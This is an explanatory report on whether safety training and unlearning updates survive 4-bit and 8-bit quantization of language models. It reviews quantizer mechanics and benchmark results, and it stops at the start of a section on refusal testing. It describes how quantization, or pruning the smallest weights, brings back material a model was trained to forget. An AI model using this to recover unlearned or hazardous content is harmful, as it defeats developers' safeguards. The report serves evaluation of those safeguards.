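# Whether small alignment updates survive low-precision deployment of language models

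## Alignment updates and low-precision weights

A large language model computes its output from billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers usually train and release those weights in 16-bit formats, but operators often run the model with 8 or 4 bits per weight. The conversion, called quantization, replaces every weight with a nearby value from a small set, which has 16 values at 4 bits. Operators quantize models mainly to save memory. The weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, fill 326 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, according to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), and 4-bit weights need roughly a quarter of that.

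Before release, developers also train a model to behave acceptably. Safety training steers it towards answers that people prefer, refusal tuning makes it decline harmful requests, and unlearning lowers its ability to reproduce particular material, such as private data or copyrighted text. Each of these changes the model's weights slightly. The alignment update, ΔW, is the weights after such training minus the weights before it.

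An alignment update can be much smaller than the gap between the values that a low-precision format can store. Suppose the largest magnitude in a group of weights is 0.06 and unlearning has moved each weight by 0.0001. A 4-bit integer format can store values 0.008 apart in this group, which is eighty times the update. At 8 bits the gap is about 0.00047, still nearly five times the update. A developer who tests the model in 16 bits and deploys it in 4 bits therefore cannot assume that the deployed model retains the tested update.

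### Why the updates are small

All three kinds of training use the ordinary training loop and differ only in the loss function. The loss function scores the model's output, and an optimizer moves each weight a small step in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. Safety training may score the model against example answers or against pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that uses such pairs, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. Refusal tuning uses the same methods on harmful requests, with a refusal as the desired answer, and usually mixes in harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

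Unlearning aims to remove the influence of a chosen set of text, called the forget set, from a model. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses the sign of ordinary training, which makes the text in the forget set less probable. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, the method continues to change the weights long after the model can no longer reproduce the text, and this damages the model's other abilities.

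Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on this. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from DPO by keeping only the rejected answer and treating each forget-set passage as one. For a passage to which the current model gives probability p and the frozen original gives p_ref, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β),

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent direction multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r = p/p_ref. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards 0 as the passage becomes improbable. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, set β to 0.1. At that value a passage of 200 tokens, each about a fifth less probable than before, pushes on the weights with only 2% of its initial force.

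Neither gradient ascent nor NPO protects the rest of the model's knowledge, even though NPO limits the updates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied both methods to a model that had learned a set of BBC news articles, and measured how well it answered questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. The score fell from 55.2 to 0.0 after either plain gradient ascent or plain NPO.

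Developers therefore add a penalty computed on a retain set, text whose knowledge should stay. One version is ordinary training on the retain set, alongside the forgetting. The other penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted word probabilities on that text have drifted from the original model's. With these penalties, the retained score in the same experiment was between 23.1 and 38.6, depending on the combination, which is a real loss but leaves the model usable. Both penalties pull the weights back towards their original values.

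The second restraint on the size of an update is the learning rate. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less, so the total change is at most roughly the peak learning rate times the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues list the peak rates in three unlearning benchmarks as 10⁻⁵ for MUSE, 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ for TOFU, and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ for RWKU. Ordinary pretraining uses rates at least ten times the highest of these, such as 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama 3 8B and 10⁻⁴ for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

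The update of 0.0001 in the example above is realistic for unlearning. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, ran NPO with a retain-set penalty on Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They stopped the runs that kept weights in 32 bits after about 58 steps, a little over one pass through the data. If every step had moved a weight by the full 0.00001 in the same direction, the total would have been about 0.0006. The root-mean-square update was 0.00011, because steps partly cancel and many are smaller than the maximum. Safety training at a higher learning rate, or for longer, can move weights further, so its updates need to be measured separately.

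### How a quantizer works

A quantizer is the procedure that assigns each weight its stored value. The commonest kind spaces those values evenly. It divides the weight by a fixed distance, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and keeps that number, the code, as a small integer. To use the weight, the software multiplies the code by the same distance again:

Q(w) = step × round(w / step).

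The step, or rounding step, is the distance between neighbouring values that the quantizer can store. With evenly spaced values, the step equals the scale, the number that converts codes back to weights. Some quantizers add an offset, called the zero point, for data that lie mostly on one side of zero. Weights are spread roughly equally on both sides, so they usually use symmetric quantizers, which omit the offset.

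The quantizer's step size depends on the largest weight magnitude it has to represent, M, and the number of bits, n. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (Gholami, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the step as 2M / (2ⁿ − 1) for a quantizer that uses the full range of integers. With M = 0.06, this is 0.12 / 15 = 0.008 at 4 bits and 0.12 / 255 ≈ 0.00047 at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues instead use M / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives 0.0075 at 4 bits, and a third formula, M / (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), gives 0.0086. The choice of formula rarely affects the argument, but it matters for reproducing a model's exact codes.

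Because the largest weight sets the step, a single outlier makes the step larger for all the weights that share its scale. If one weight in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.06, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.008 to 0.04. Quantizers limit this by splitting each weight matrix into groups, often of 64 or 128 weights, and giving each group its own scale. Coarser schemes use one scale for each output channel (one row of the matrix) or for the whole matrix. Smaller groups give smaller steps on average but need more scales. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight.

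A quantizer can also use a scale too small to cover the largest weight. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off. The quantizer stores weights beyond the range at its nearest edge, which causes clipping error. It rounds weights inside the range with an error of at most half a step, and a tighter range makes that step smaller.

In this report, the zero cell is the range of weights that rounds to zero. On an evenly spaced grid, it extends half a step to either side of zero, so in the example it runs from −0.004 to 0.004 at 4 bits. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the zero cell contains about 16% of them at 4 bits and about 1% at 8 bits.

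Dividing a weight of 0.0031 from the example group by the 4-bit step size of 0.008 gives 0.39, which rounds to 0, so the quantizer stores 0. At 8 bits, the same weight is 6.59 steps, which rounds to 7, and seven steps equal 0.00329. The table repeats the calculation for two more weights from the group, then for all three after an update of +0.0001.

| Weight | Stored at 4 bits | Stored at 8 bits | 4 bits, after the update | 8 bits, after the update |
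|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0031 | 0 (code 0) | 0.00329 (code 7) | 0 (code 0) | 0.00329 (code 7) |
| −0.0210 | −0.024 (code −3) | −0.02118 (code −45) | −0.024 (code −3) | −0.02071 (code −44) |
| 0.01195 | 0.008 (code 1) | 0.01176 (code 25) | 0.016 (code 2) | 0.01224 (code 26) |

The update to the weight 0.0031 vanishes at both widths. The update to −0.0210 vanishes at 4 bits but changes the stored value at 8 bits. The weight 0.01195 lies just below 0.012, the boundary between two codes, so an update of 0.0001 moves its stored 4-bit value by 0.008. Few weights lie this close to a boundary, but a model has billions of weights. Zhang and colleagues write that a weight change must exceed the step to survive rounding, but the last row contradicts this. Abitante and colleagues state more exactly that the change must move the weight into a different rounding interval.

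Many 4-bit deployments store weights as 4-bit codes, then convert them back to 16-bit numbers for multiplication, as *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes for its own system. This restores the precision of the arithmetic but cannot recover a difference between two weights that were rounded to the same code.

### Number formats

Integer formats such as INT8 and INT4 have the even spacing just described, whereas floating-point formats space small values more closely than large ones. Floating-point formats store a sign, an exponent and a few fraction bits (the mantissa), which places a fixed number of values between each power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore doubles at every power of two.

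Rounding in the 32-bit format fp32 is negligible here. The 16-bit format bf16 covers nearly the same range with 8 significant bits, and most models are trained or released in it. Near a weight of 0.02, bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, slightly more than the size of the example update. This gap matters when a trainer writes weights back in bf16 after every step.

The two common FP8 layouts are E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits and a largest value of 448. E5M2 trades a mantissa bit for range and reaches 57,344, as *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) sets out. FP8 and INT8 both use 8 bits, but they affect small updates differently because their values are spaced differently. If the scale maps 0.06 to 448, E4M3 values near a weight of 0.02 are about 0.0021 apart, more than four times the INT8 step, while close to zero FP8 values are much more finely spaced than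 INT8 values.

The placement of the values matters most at 4 bits, because there are so few of them. Dettmers and colleagues based NF4 (NormalFloat) on the observation that trained weights are roughly normally distributed. In their test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 7.5% of neurons failed a normality test that would reject 5% by chance. NF4 takes its values from the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that each should receive about the same number of weights. It then scales the values to the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies them by the largest weight in a group of 64. The values are closer together near zero than at the ends. They are also asymmetric, with seven negative values, zero, and eight positive ones. In the example group, the values on either side of zero are −0.0055 and 0.0048.

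FP4 refers to two different sets of values. The hardware layout, E2M1, has zero and the magnitudes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 (*BATQuant*, 2026). In the FP4 format of bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, the smallest non-zero magnitude is 1/192 of the largest weight, and the next is 1/6 of it. In the example group, these are 0.0003 and 0.01. Yuan and Yuan treat zero and its two close neighbours as a single central cluster, which in this group includes every weight between −0.0052 and 0.0052, about a fifth of the total.

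MXFP4 stores weights as E2M1 values with a shared scale for every 32 weights, and the scale must be a power of two. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a conversion rule that rounds the scale down. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, the scale is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078. Dividing 0.06 by this scale gives 7.68, but the largest E2M1 value is 6, so the weight is stored as 0.047, about a fifth too small. NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, uses blocks of 16 weights and a finer scale that avoids most of this error. Knowing that a model runs in "4-bit floating point" is therefore not enough to reconstruct its weights, and *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, also calls for the block size and the format of the scale.

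The next table applies each format to weights whose largest magnitude is 0.06.

| Format | Gap between values near 0.02 | Zero cell |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.000000002 | negligible |
| bf16 | 0.00012 | negligible |
| INT8 | 0.00047 | −0.00024 to 0.00024 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.0021 | negligible |
| INT4 | 0.008 | −0.004 to 0.004 |
| NF4 | about 0.006 | −0.0027 to 0.0024 |
| FP4 (bitsandbytes) | 0.005 to 0.01 | −0.00016 to 0.00016, inside the wider central cluster |
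| MXFP4 | 0.008 | −0.002 to 0.002 |

In every 4-bit format here, the gaps between representable values around a typical weight are at least fifty times the size of the example update. The formats differ more in how they handle values near zero.

### Methods that do more than round

Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a finished model to low precision without training it further. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Other methods first run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model, and use the results to decide how to round.

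GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, is designed to preserve each layer's output on the calibration text, even at the expense of larger errors in individual weights. It rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to offset the rounding error. The size of each adjustment depends on how the layer's inputs vary together, which is captured by the inverse of a matrix (the Hessian) computed on the calibration text. Because these adjustments change a weight before it is rounded, its final code can differ from the one that plain rounding would give. Whether an alignment update changes that code therefore also depends on the other weights and the calibration text.

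*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the finding that between 0.1% and 1% of weight channels matter far more than the rest, and that large input activations identify them better than large weights do. The method multiplies these channels by a factor before rounding and divides the corresponding inputs by the same factor. This would leave the layer's output unchanged if there were no rounding, but it shrinks the effective rounding step for the important channels. In a 3-bit test on the model OPT-6.7B, doubling the top 1% of channels cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the 16-bit model. An update to an important weight is therefore still rounded to low precision in AWQ, but with a finer step. Lin and colleagues tried storing the most important weights in high precision and rejected it as awkward for hardware, although Zhang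 and colleagues describe AWQ as working that way.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes rounding in the training loop. The forward pass uses rounded weights, so the loss reflects the model as it will run, while the optimizer updates a higher-precision copy. Small changes can accumulate in that copy until a weight rounds to a different value. QAT requires further training, which takes data and computing time.

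Rounding, however, has no useful gradient. Its output is constant between rounding boundaries and jumps at them, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide weight updates. The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but sets the derivative of rounding to 1 in the backward pass, as if rounding left the weight unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact, but Gholami and colleagues report that it often works well except at extremely low precision, such as one bit per weight.

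### Two ways for an update to fail

Anyone deploying a quantized model needs to know whether the alignment update still works, and it can fail in two different ways.

Rounding can remove the update. If every changed weight rounds to the code it had before, the quantized updated model is identical to the quantized original, and the effect of the training is lost. Yuan and Yuan call this erasure of the weight changes "snap-back", and they call the return of the behaviour "rebound". Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding brings back much of the text that unlearning had suppressed, and they proposed near-erasure as the explanation.

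Rounding can also preserve the update but change the behaviour that depends on it. At 4 bits, the example quantizer shifts weights throughout the network by up to 0.004, forty times the size of the update. The safety-trained model's refusals, for example, depend on all these weights as well as on the update. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, report a clear case with a harmless trait, a preference for pandas trained into the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two 4-bit quantizers each kept more than 99% of the weight change, but the probability that the model named the panda as its favourite animal rose from about 55% to 64% under one and fell to about 29% under the other.

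A behavioural test on the quantized model can detect either failure but cannot tell them apart, because suppressed text may reappear in both cases. To distinguish them, a developer must compare the stored weights of two quantized models, one made from the original model and one from the updated version. If quantization erased the update, the developer can make the update larger or the quantization step smaller. If the update survived but the behaviour changed anyway, a larger update may not help, and the developer should first reconsider the choice of quantizer.

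## Testing whether unlearned material returns after quantization

A behavioural test of unlearning needs three models. The original model was trained on all the data, including the forget set, which is the material to be unlearned. The unlearned model is the original after unlearning. The retrained model was trained only on the retain set, which is the rest of the data, so its behaviour is the target for the unlearned model. The tester runs each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits and measures how much of the forget set it can reproduce.

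If the unlearned model scores higher at 4 bits than at 16, some of the material has come back. It is harder to say how much, because quantization also changes recall in models that haven't undergone unlearning. For example, a model that has memorized a passage may no longer recall it after its weights are rounded.

*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured that loss in Pythia, a family of open models with published lists of the passages each one memorized. Sasi gave the models the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a memorized passage and counted how often they produced the next 32 exactly. The 1-billion-parameter model succeeded on 83.0% of passages at 16 bits, 82.6% at 8 bits and 59.6% in the 4-bit format NF4. The 410-million-parameter model fell from 82.2% at 16 bits to 22.8% in NF4.

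The ceiling for a quantized unlearned model is the original model's score at the same precision. Suppose a developer had unlearned these passages from the smaller model, and its 4-bit version still reproduced 20% of them. The original reproduces only 22.8% at 4 bits, so nearly everything that could return has returned. Comparing the 20% with the 82.2% that the original reproduces before quantization would make the unlearning look fairly successful. The ceiling has to be measured for each model, since Sasi's results do not give a rule for predicting it. The share of memorized passages that survived NF4 was 39% at 160 million parameters, 27% at 410 million and 72% at 1 billion.

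The model retrained without the forget set provides the baseline score, which is usually above zero because a model can guess or can know related facts from the retain set. Quantizing this model too shows whether rounding raises forget-set scores in any model. If only the unlearned model's score rises, the extra recall must come from its training on the forget set. The test also needs a retain-set score, because a model that can no longer answer anything will pass every test of forgetting.

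### The MUSE measures

Zhang and colleagues presented their version of this test at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used two sets of text from the MUSE benchmark, News and Books. News consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, some for the model to forget and some for it to retain. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them.

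MUSE also supplies the original and retrained models. Both come from 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained on the texts, Llama-2 for News and ICLM for Books. The original model was fine-tuned on both the forget and retain sets, and the retrained model on the retain set alone. Producing the retrained control takes little compute here because the forget set entered the model only during fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, an exact control would require pretraining the model again.

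*MUSE* evaluates unlearning methods on six measures. Zhang and colleagues used four of them, leaving out the two that test how well a method handles large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

Verbatim recall tests whether the model can recite the text. The tester gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. ROUGE-L is more lenient than Sasi's exact match. The retrained News model scores 20.8 even though it has never seen the articles.

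Forget-set knowledge is the ROUGE-L score of the model's answers against reference answers, for questions about excerpts from the forget set. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the reference answers. Retained knowledge is the same score computed on the retain set, and it is the only one of the four measures on which a high score is good.

Privacy leakage asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was in the training data. An attack estimates how familiar each passage looks to the model, and the tester computes an AUC. In this setup, that is the probability that a forget-set passage looks less familiar than a comparable passage that no model was trained on. The leakage score is

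100 × (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

The ideal score is 0. A large negative score means the forgotten text still looks familiar to the model, while a large positive score means it looks unusually unfamiliar, which also makes it identifiable.

### The return at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and combined with a KL penalty on the retain set. They trained for ten epochs on News and five on Books, then quantized the models by plain rounding. The table shows verbatim recall.

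| Model | News, 16 bits | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Books, 16 bits | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | not given | 18.5 | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
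| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Verbatim recall of the unlearned material rose after quantization to 4 bits for all four methods that protect retained knowledge. On News, recall for three of them came within about a point of the quantized original model's. Rounding alone does not explain the rise, because the retrained model's verbatim recall fell slightly on both sets.

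For gradient ascent with retain training on Books, testing only verbatim recitation would have missed most of the knowledge that returned. The forget-set knowledge score rose from 2.9 to 33.7, compared with 24.1 for the retrained model and 36.8 for the original at 4 bits. The verbatim score of 17.9 looks fairly safe because it is close to the retrained model's 13.6.

Quantization could change the privacy leakage score from strongly positive to strongly negative. For NPO with retain training on News, the score fell from 107.2 at 16 bits to −99.8 at 4 bits, the same as the original model's.

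Retained knowledge usually rose as well. On News, it went from 23.1 to 45.8 for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, so a developer who checked only general usefulness would have concluded that quantization had improved the model.

That parallel rise makes the knowledge scores harder to interpret. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, counts a rise after quantization as recovery of the forgotten material only if a matched control set does not change by a similar amount. In the News example just given, forget-set knowledge rose by 23.8 points and retained knowledge by 22.7, so under that rule the forget-set rise could simply reflect the repair of general damage. However, at 4 bits the unlearned model scores 50.9 on the forget-set questions and the retrained model scores 36.0, so general repair cannot easily account for the whole rise.

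Zhang and colleagues also tested RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people. Gradient ascent had cut the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3. For a model trained to reply that it does not know the answer, rounding raised the score on adversarial questions, which are designed to elicit the facts, from 34.2 to 66.9. The original model scored 77.7. The increase was smaller for NPO, whose score on direct questions rose from 36.1 to 42.7.

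### Where 89% and 83% come from

Zhang and colleagues' summary figures depend on what the scores are divided by, as the row for gradient ascent with a KL penalty on Books shows.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Forget-set knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4 bits | 85.3 | 36.8 | −60.1 | 50.5 |
| Retrained, 16 bits | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
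| Retrained, 4 bits | 13.6 | 24.1 | −3.2 | 62.0 |
| Unlearned, 16 bits | 13.0 | 15.1 | −40.8 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 12.4 | 10.1 | −37.9 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 75.6 | 34.6 | −60.0 | 51.3 |

Zhang and colleagues write that this model retains 13% of its original knowledge at 16 bits and about 89% after quantization. The 13% is the unlearned model's 16-bit score divided by the original model's 16-bit score (13.0 / 99.8). The 89% is the unlearned model's 4-bit score divided by the quantized original's score (75.6 / 85.3). Dividing that 4-bit score by the original's 16-bit score gives 76% (75.6 / 99.8).

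The 4-bit unlearned model recites about three quarters as well as the 16-bit original, and about nine tenths as well as the original would at 4 bits. Both figures are correct, but the second is the better measure of how far quantization has undone the unlearning because it compares the models at the same precision.

Neither figure allows for the floor. Subtracting the retrained model's score at 4 bits gives

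(75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6) = 86%.

At 16 bits, the unlearned model scores 13.0, below the retrained model's 14.3. By this measure, unlearning had removed everything that training on the novels had added, and rounding then restored 86% of the maximum possible.

In the paper's best-known result, unlearning methods that protect retained knowledge leave an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues give no formula, but one calculation reproduces both numbers. It adds up the four methods' verbatim and forget-set knowledge scores on both sets of text, then divides by four times the original model's total at the same precision. This gives 240.6 / 1,126.0 = 21% at 16 bits and 697.0 / 842.8 = 83% at 4 bits.

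The same calculation gives the retrained model 34% at 16 bits and 44% at 4 bits, although it never saw the forget set. The 83% should therefore be compared with 44% rather than zero. Measured from that baseline, the four methods recover about 69% of the gap between the retrained and original models at 4 bits, which is still a large failure but a smaller one than 83% would be.

The 16-bit scores are also less certain than the 4-bit ones. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty on Books, the paper's main table lists 16-bit scores of 13.0 for verbatim recall and 33.7 for retained knowledge, but a later table lists 23.8 and 51.9. The 4-bit scores are identical in both tables. Verbatim recall rebounds by a large amount with either set of figures, but quantization appears to improve retained knowledge only with those in the main table.

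### Eight bits, GPTQ and AWQ

At 8 bits, no unlearned model's verbatim score changed by more than 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from the 4-bit results to the finer rounding step at 8 bits.

However, the 8-bit conversion cut the original model's verbatim recall on News from 58.4 to 40.8, and its forget-set knowledge on Books from 59.4 to 45.1. When the original model's score falls, an unlearned model's percentage of that score can rise even if little of the material has returned. On News, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL penalty had 24% of the original's verbatim recall at 16 bits and 38% at 8 bits, but its own score rose only from 14.1 to 15.3. Raw scores should therefore accompany any percentage.

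Zhang and colleagues applied GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits to the News models to see whether more careful quantizers would avoid the problem. The results were close to those of plain rounding. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, verbatim recall was 33.2 under GPTQ and 33.7 under AWQ, compared with 33.8 under plain rounding. The largest difference was for NPO with retain training, which scored 29.4 under AWQ and 33.2 under plain rounding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods don't preserve the forgetting because they are calibrated on general text.

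Yuan and Yuan point out that the paper does not state the group sizes for GPTQ and AWQ, and their tests show that this setting can determine the result. They quantized one unlearned News model several times with GPTQ, changing only the group size. With groups of 64, 128 or 256, verbatim recall changed by between −1.4 and +2.1 points. With one scale for each output channel, it rose by 10.1 points. The comparison uses a single training run, but it shows that "4-bit GPTQ" is an incomplete description of a test without the group size.

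### Models too damaged to test

Plain gradient ascent wipes out the knowledge the model was meant to retain, as noted earlier for News. Its score for retained knowledge is zero on both sets of text at every precision. Its score for verbatim recall is also zero at every precision, which could be mistaken for robust unlearning, but Zhang and colleagues call this apparent success misleading.

At 16 bits, a model unlearned with plain NPO also scores zero on every metric except privacy, but some of its abilities return at 4 bits. On News, its retained knowledge score rises to 27.9 and its verbatim recall score to 16.2.

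RMU shows a similar pattern. This method changes the model's internal activations on the forget set instead of directly lowering the probability of the text. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Books, the 16-bit RMU model scored 0.0 for retained knowledge and 14.2 for verbatim recall. At 4 bits, these scores rose to 41.8 and 50.5. No developer would deploy a model that scores 0.0 for retained knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of how RMU behaves at settings that leave the model usable.

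### Later tests

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) repeated the MUSE test with the original and retrained models at 4 bits in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. They also included SimNPO, a version of NPO that omits the frozen reference model and adjusts for text length.

Two participants in courses run by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, used a different benchmark, TOFU, and posted their results on the forum LessWrong. TOFU tests how well a model forgets facts about invented authors, which it cannot have learned in pretraining. Both participants mainly measured the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning* tested a 1-billion-parameter one.

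The table shows verbatim recall for MUSE and answer probability (as a percentage) for TOFU. GradDiff is another name for gradient ascent with retain training.

| Test | Method | 16 bits | 4 bits | Retrained | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE News | NPO + KL penalty | 6.3 | 39.4 | 20.1 | 46.4 |
| MUSE News | SimNPO | 8.0 | 37.6 | 20.1 | 46.4 |
| MUSE Books | NPO + KL penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 | 14.0 | 94.0 |
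| MUSE Books | SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 14.0 | 94.0 |
| MUSE Books | RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 94.0 |
| TOFU, 8B | GradDiff | 2.8 | 67.2 | 10.4 | 99.2 |
| TOFU, 8B | SimNPO | 8.8 | 21.0 | 10.4 | 99.2 |
| TOFU, 8B | RMU | 6.7 | 64.9 | 10.4 | 99.2 |
| TOFU, 1B | NPO | 20.9 | 35.3 | 11.6 | 88.1 |

The last two columns show 4-bit models for MUSE but unquantized ones for TOFU. The TOFU results therefore have no ceiling measured at the same precision, and may understate how much of the recoverable material came back. In the 8B test, 8-bit conversion again had little effect, raising the three scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

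The rebound is well replicated, but its size seems to vary between tests of the same method. With SimNPO, it was strong on MUSE Books and only modest on TOFU. With RMU, it appeared in Zhang and colleagues' test and in the 8B TOFU test, but not in Di Gennaro and colleagues' test. Di Gennaro and colleagues' 16-bit RMU model still scored about 22 on the forget-set questions for Books, whereas Zhang and colleagues' scored zero, so the two groups appear to have tested quite different RMU models.

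The ceilings also differ, so a tester cannot use one from another paper. At 4 bits, the original News model scored 46.4 for Di Gennaro and colleagues and 34.2 for Zhang and colleagues, although the model's 16-bit scores in the two papers were about a point apart.

The 1B TOFU test is the most reassuring, with some qualifications. It measures recovery as the rise after compression divided by the gap between the unlearned model and the original. NPO recovered 22%, while SimNPO and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" recovered 3% or less. NPO had not fully worked even before compression, since its score of 20.9% was well above the retrained model's 11.6%. A manual check of the quantized NPO model's answers to 20 questions found none of the forgotten names, titles or awards. A higher probability for the right answer does not always mean that the model will produce it, so a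 test should also include freely generated answers.

Yuan and Yuan provide the best evidence that the result on News holds across training runs. They trained NPO with retain training three times, stopping each run early to keep the model from forgetting too much. In the FP4 format of the bitsandbytes library, verbatim recall rose by an average of 24.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In separate runs, they tested 15 neighbouring checkpoints, and recall rose by 20.4 to 27.1 points in every one. With NF4, another 4-bit format, the average rise was only 5.3 points. Yuan and Yuan attribute much of the effect to storing weights in 16 bits during unlearning, so the result may apply less to trainers that store them differently.

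Several papers that propose new unlearning methods have run similar tests on existing ones:

- Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, report that existing methods recover almost all the forgotten knowledge at 4 bits.
- *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested gradient-based methods on three sizes of Llama. At 1 and 3 billion parameters, their NF4 versions lost either general ability or some of the forgetting.
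- Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found large rebounds on TOFU, but they simulated 4-bit rounding only in the adapters, small trained matrices added to a frozen model. They note that a model with the adapters merged in behaves differently.

*KUDA* (2026) is an exception. It used Zhang and colleagues' protocol to test its own unlearning method, which alters internal representations. It found no consistent return of the unlearned material at 8 or 4 bits, either on MUSE or on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The model lost some general ability at 4 bits, so part of this stability may come from the model being weaker.

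### What a rebound leaves open

A rebound in scores is not enough to establish its cause, because two models can have similar scores and different weights. Zhang and colleagues propose that quantization nearly erases the unlearning update, and the row worked through above is consistent with that. At 4 bits, the unlearned model is within 10 points of the original on verbatim recall and within about 2 points on the other three measures.

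Another row in the same data implies that some of the update survived quantization. After gradient ascent with retain training on Books, the 4-bit model answered forget-set questions almost as well as the quantized original (33.7 against 36.8), but its verbatim recall was much lower (17.9 against 85.3). If rounding had returned every weight to its original code, both scores would match the original's. The surviving part of the update still suppressed verbatim recall but had little effect on question answering.

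Unlearned material can also return without any rounding. In the 8B TOFU test, setting the smallest 20% of the unlearned models' weights to zero, while keeping the models at their usual precision, raised the probability of the correct answer to 97.9% for GradDiff and 96.3% for RMU. Both figures are well above the 4-bit results, even though the other 80% of the weights kept their updates exactly. The largest GradDiff changes were concentrated among the smallest weights, which the behavioural scores alone could not have revealed, so pruning may have removed the part of the update that mattered most.

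If the unlearned text does not return after quantization, the result is just as ambiguous. The update may have survived, or quantization may have destroyed the memory that the update was suppressing, as it did for most passages in Sasi's 410-million-parameter model. Testing the original model at the same precision separates these cases. If it can still reproduce the text and the unlearned model cannot, the forgetting has held for that quantizer and that measure.

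## Testing whether refusals hold after quantization

In a refusal test, a person or a program has to decide whether each answer declines the request, because there is no reference like the forgotten text in an unlearning test. The tester sends the same requests to the aligned model at 16 bits and to the quantized version, which should use the quantizer, group size, software and prompt format of the deployment. As with unlearning, the tester should also run the test at both precisions on the model from before safety training.

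### Requests, samples and judges

Most studies take their harmful requests from public benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 instructions that ask for material such as threats, misinformation and help with cybercrime. Do-Not-Answer has 939 instructions that a model should decline. The studies report either a refusal rate or an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

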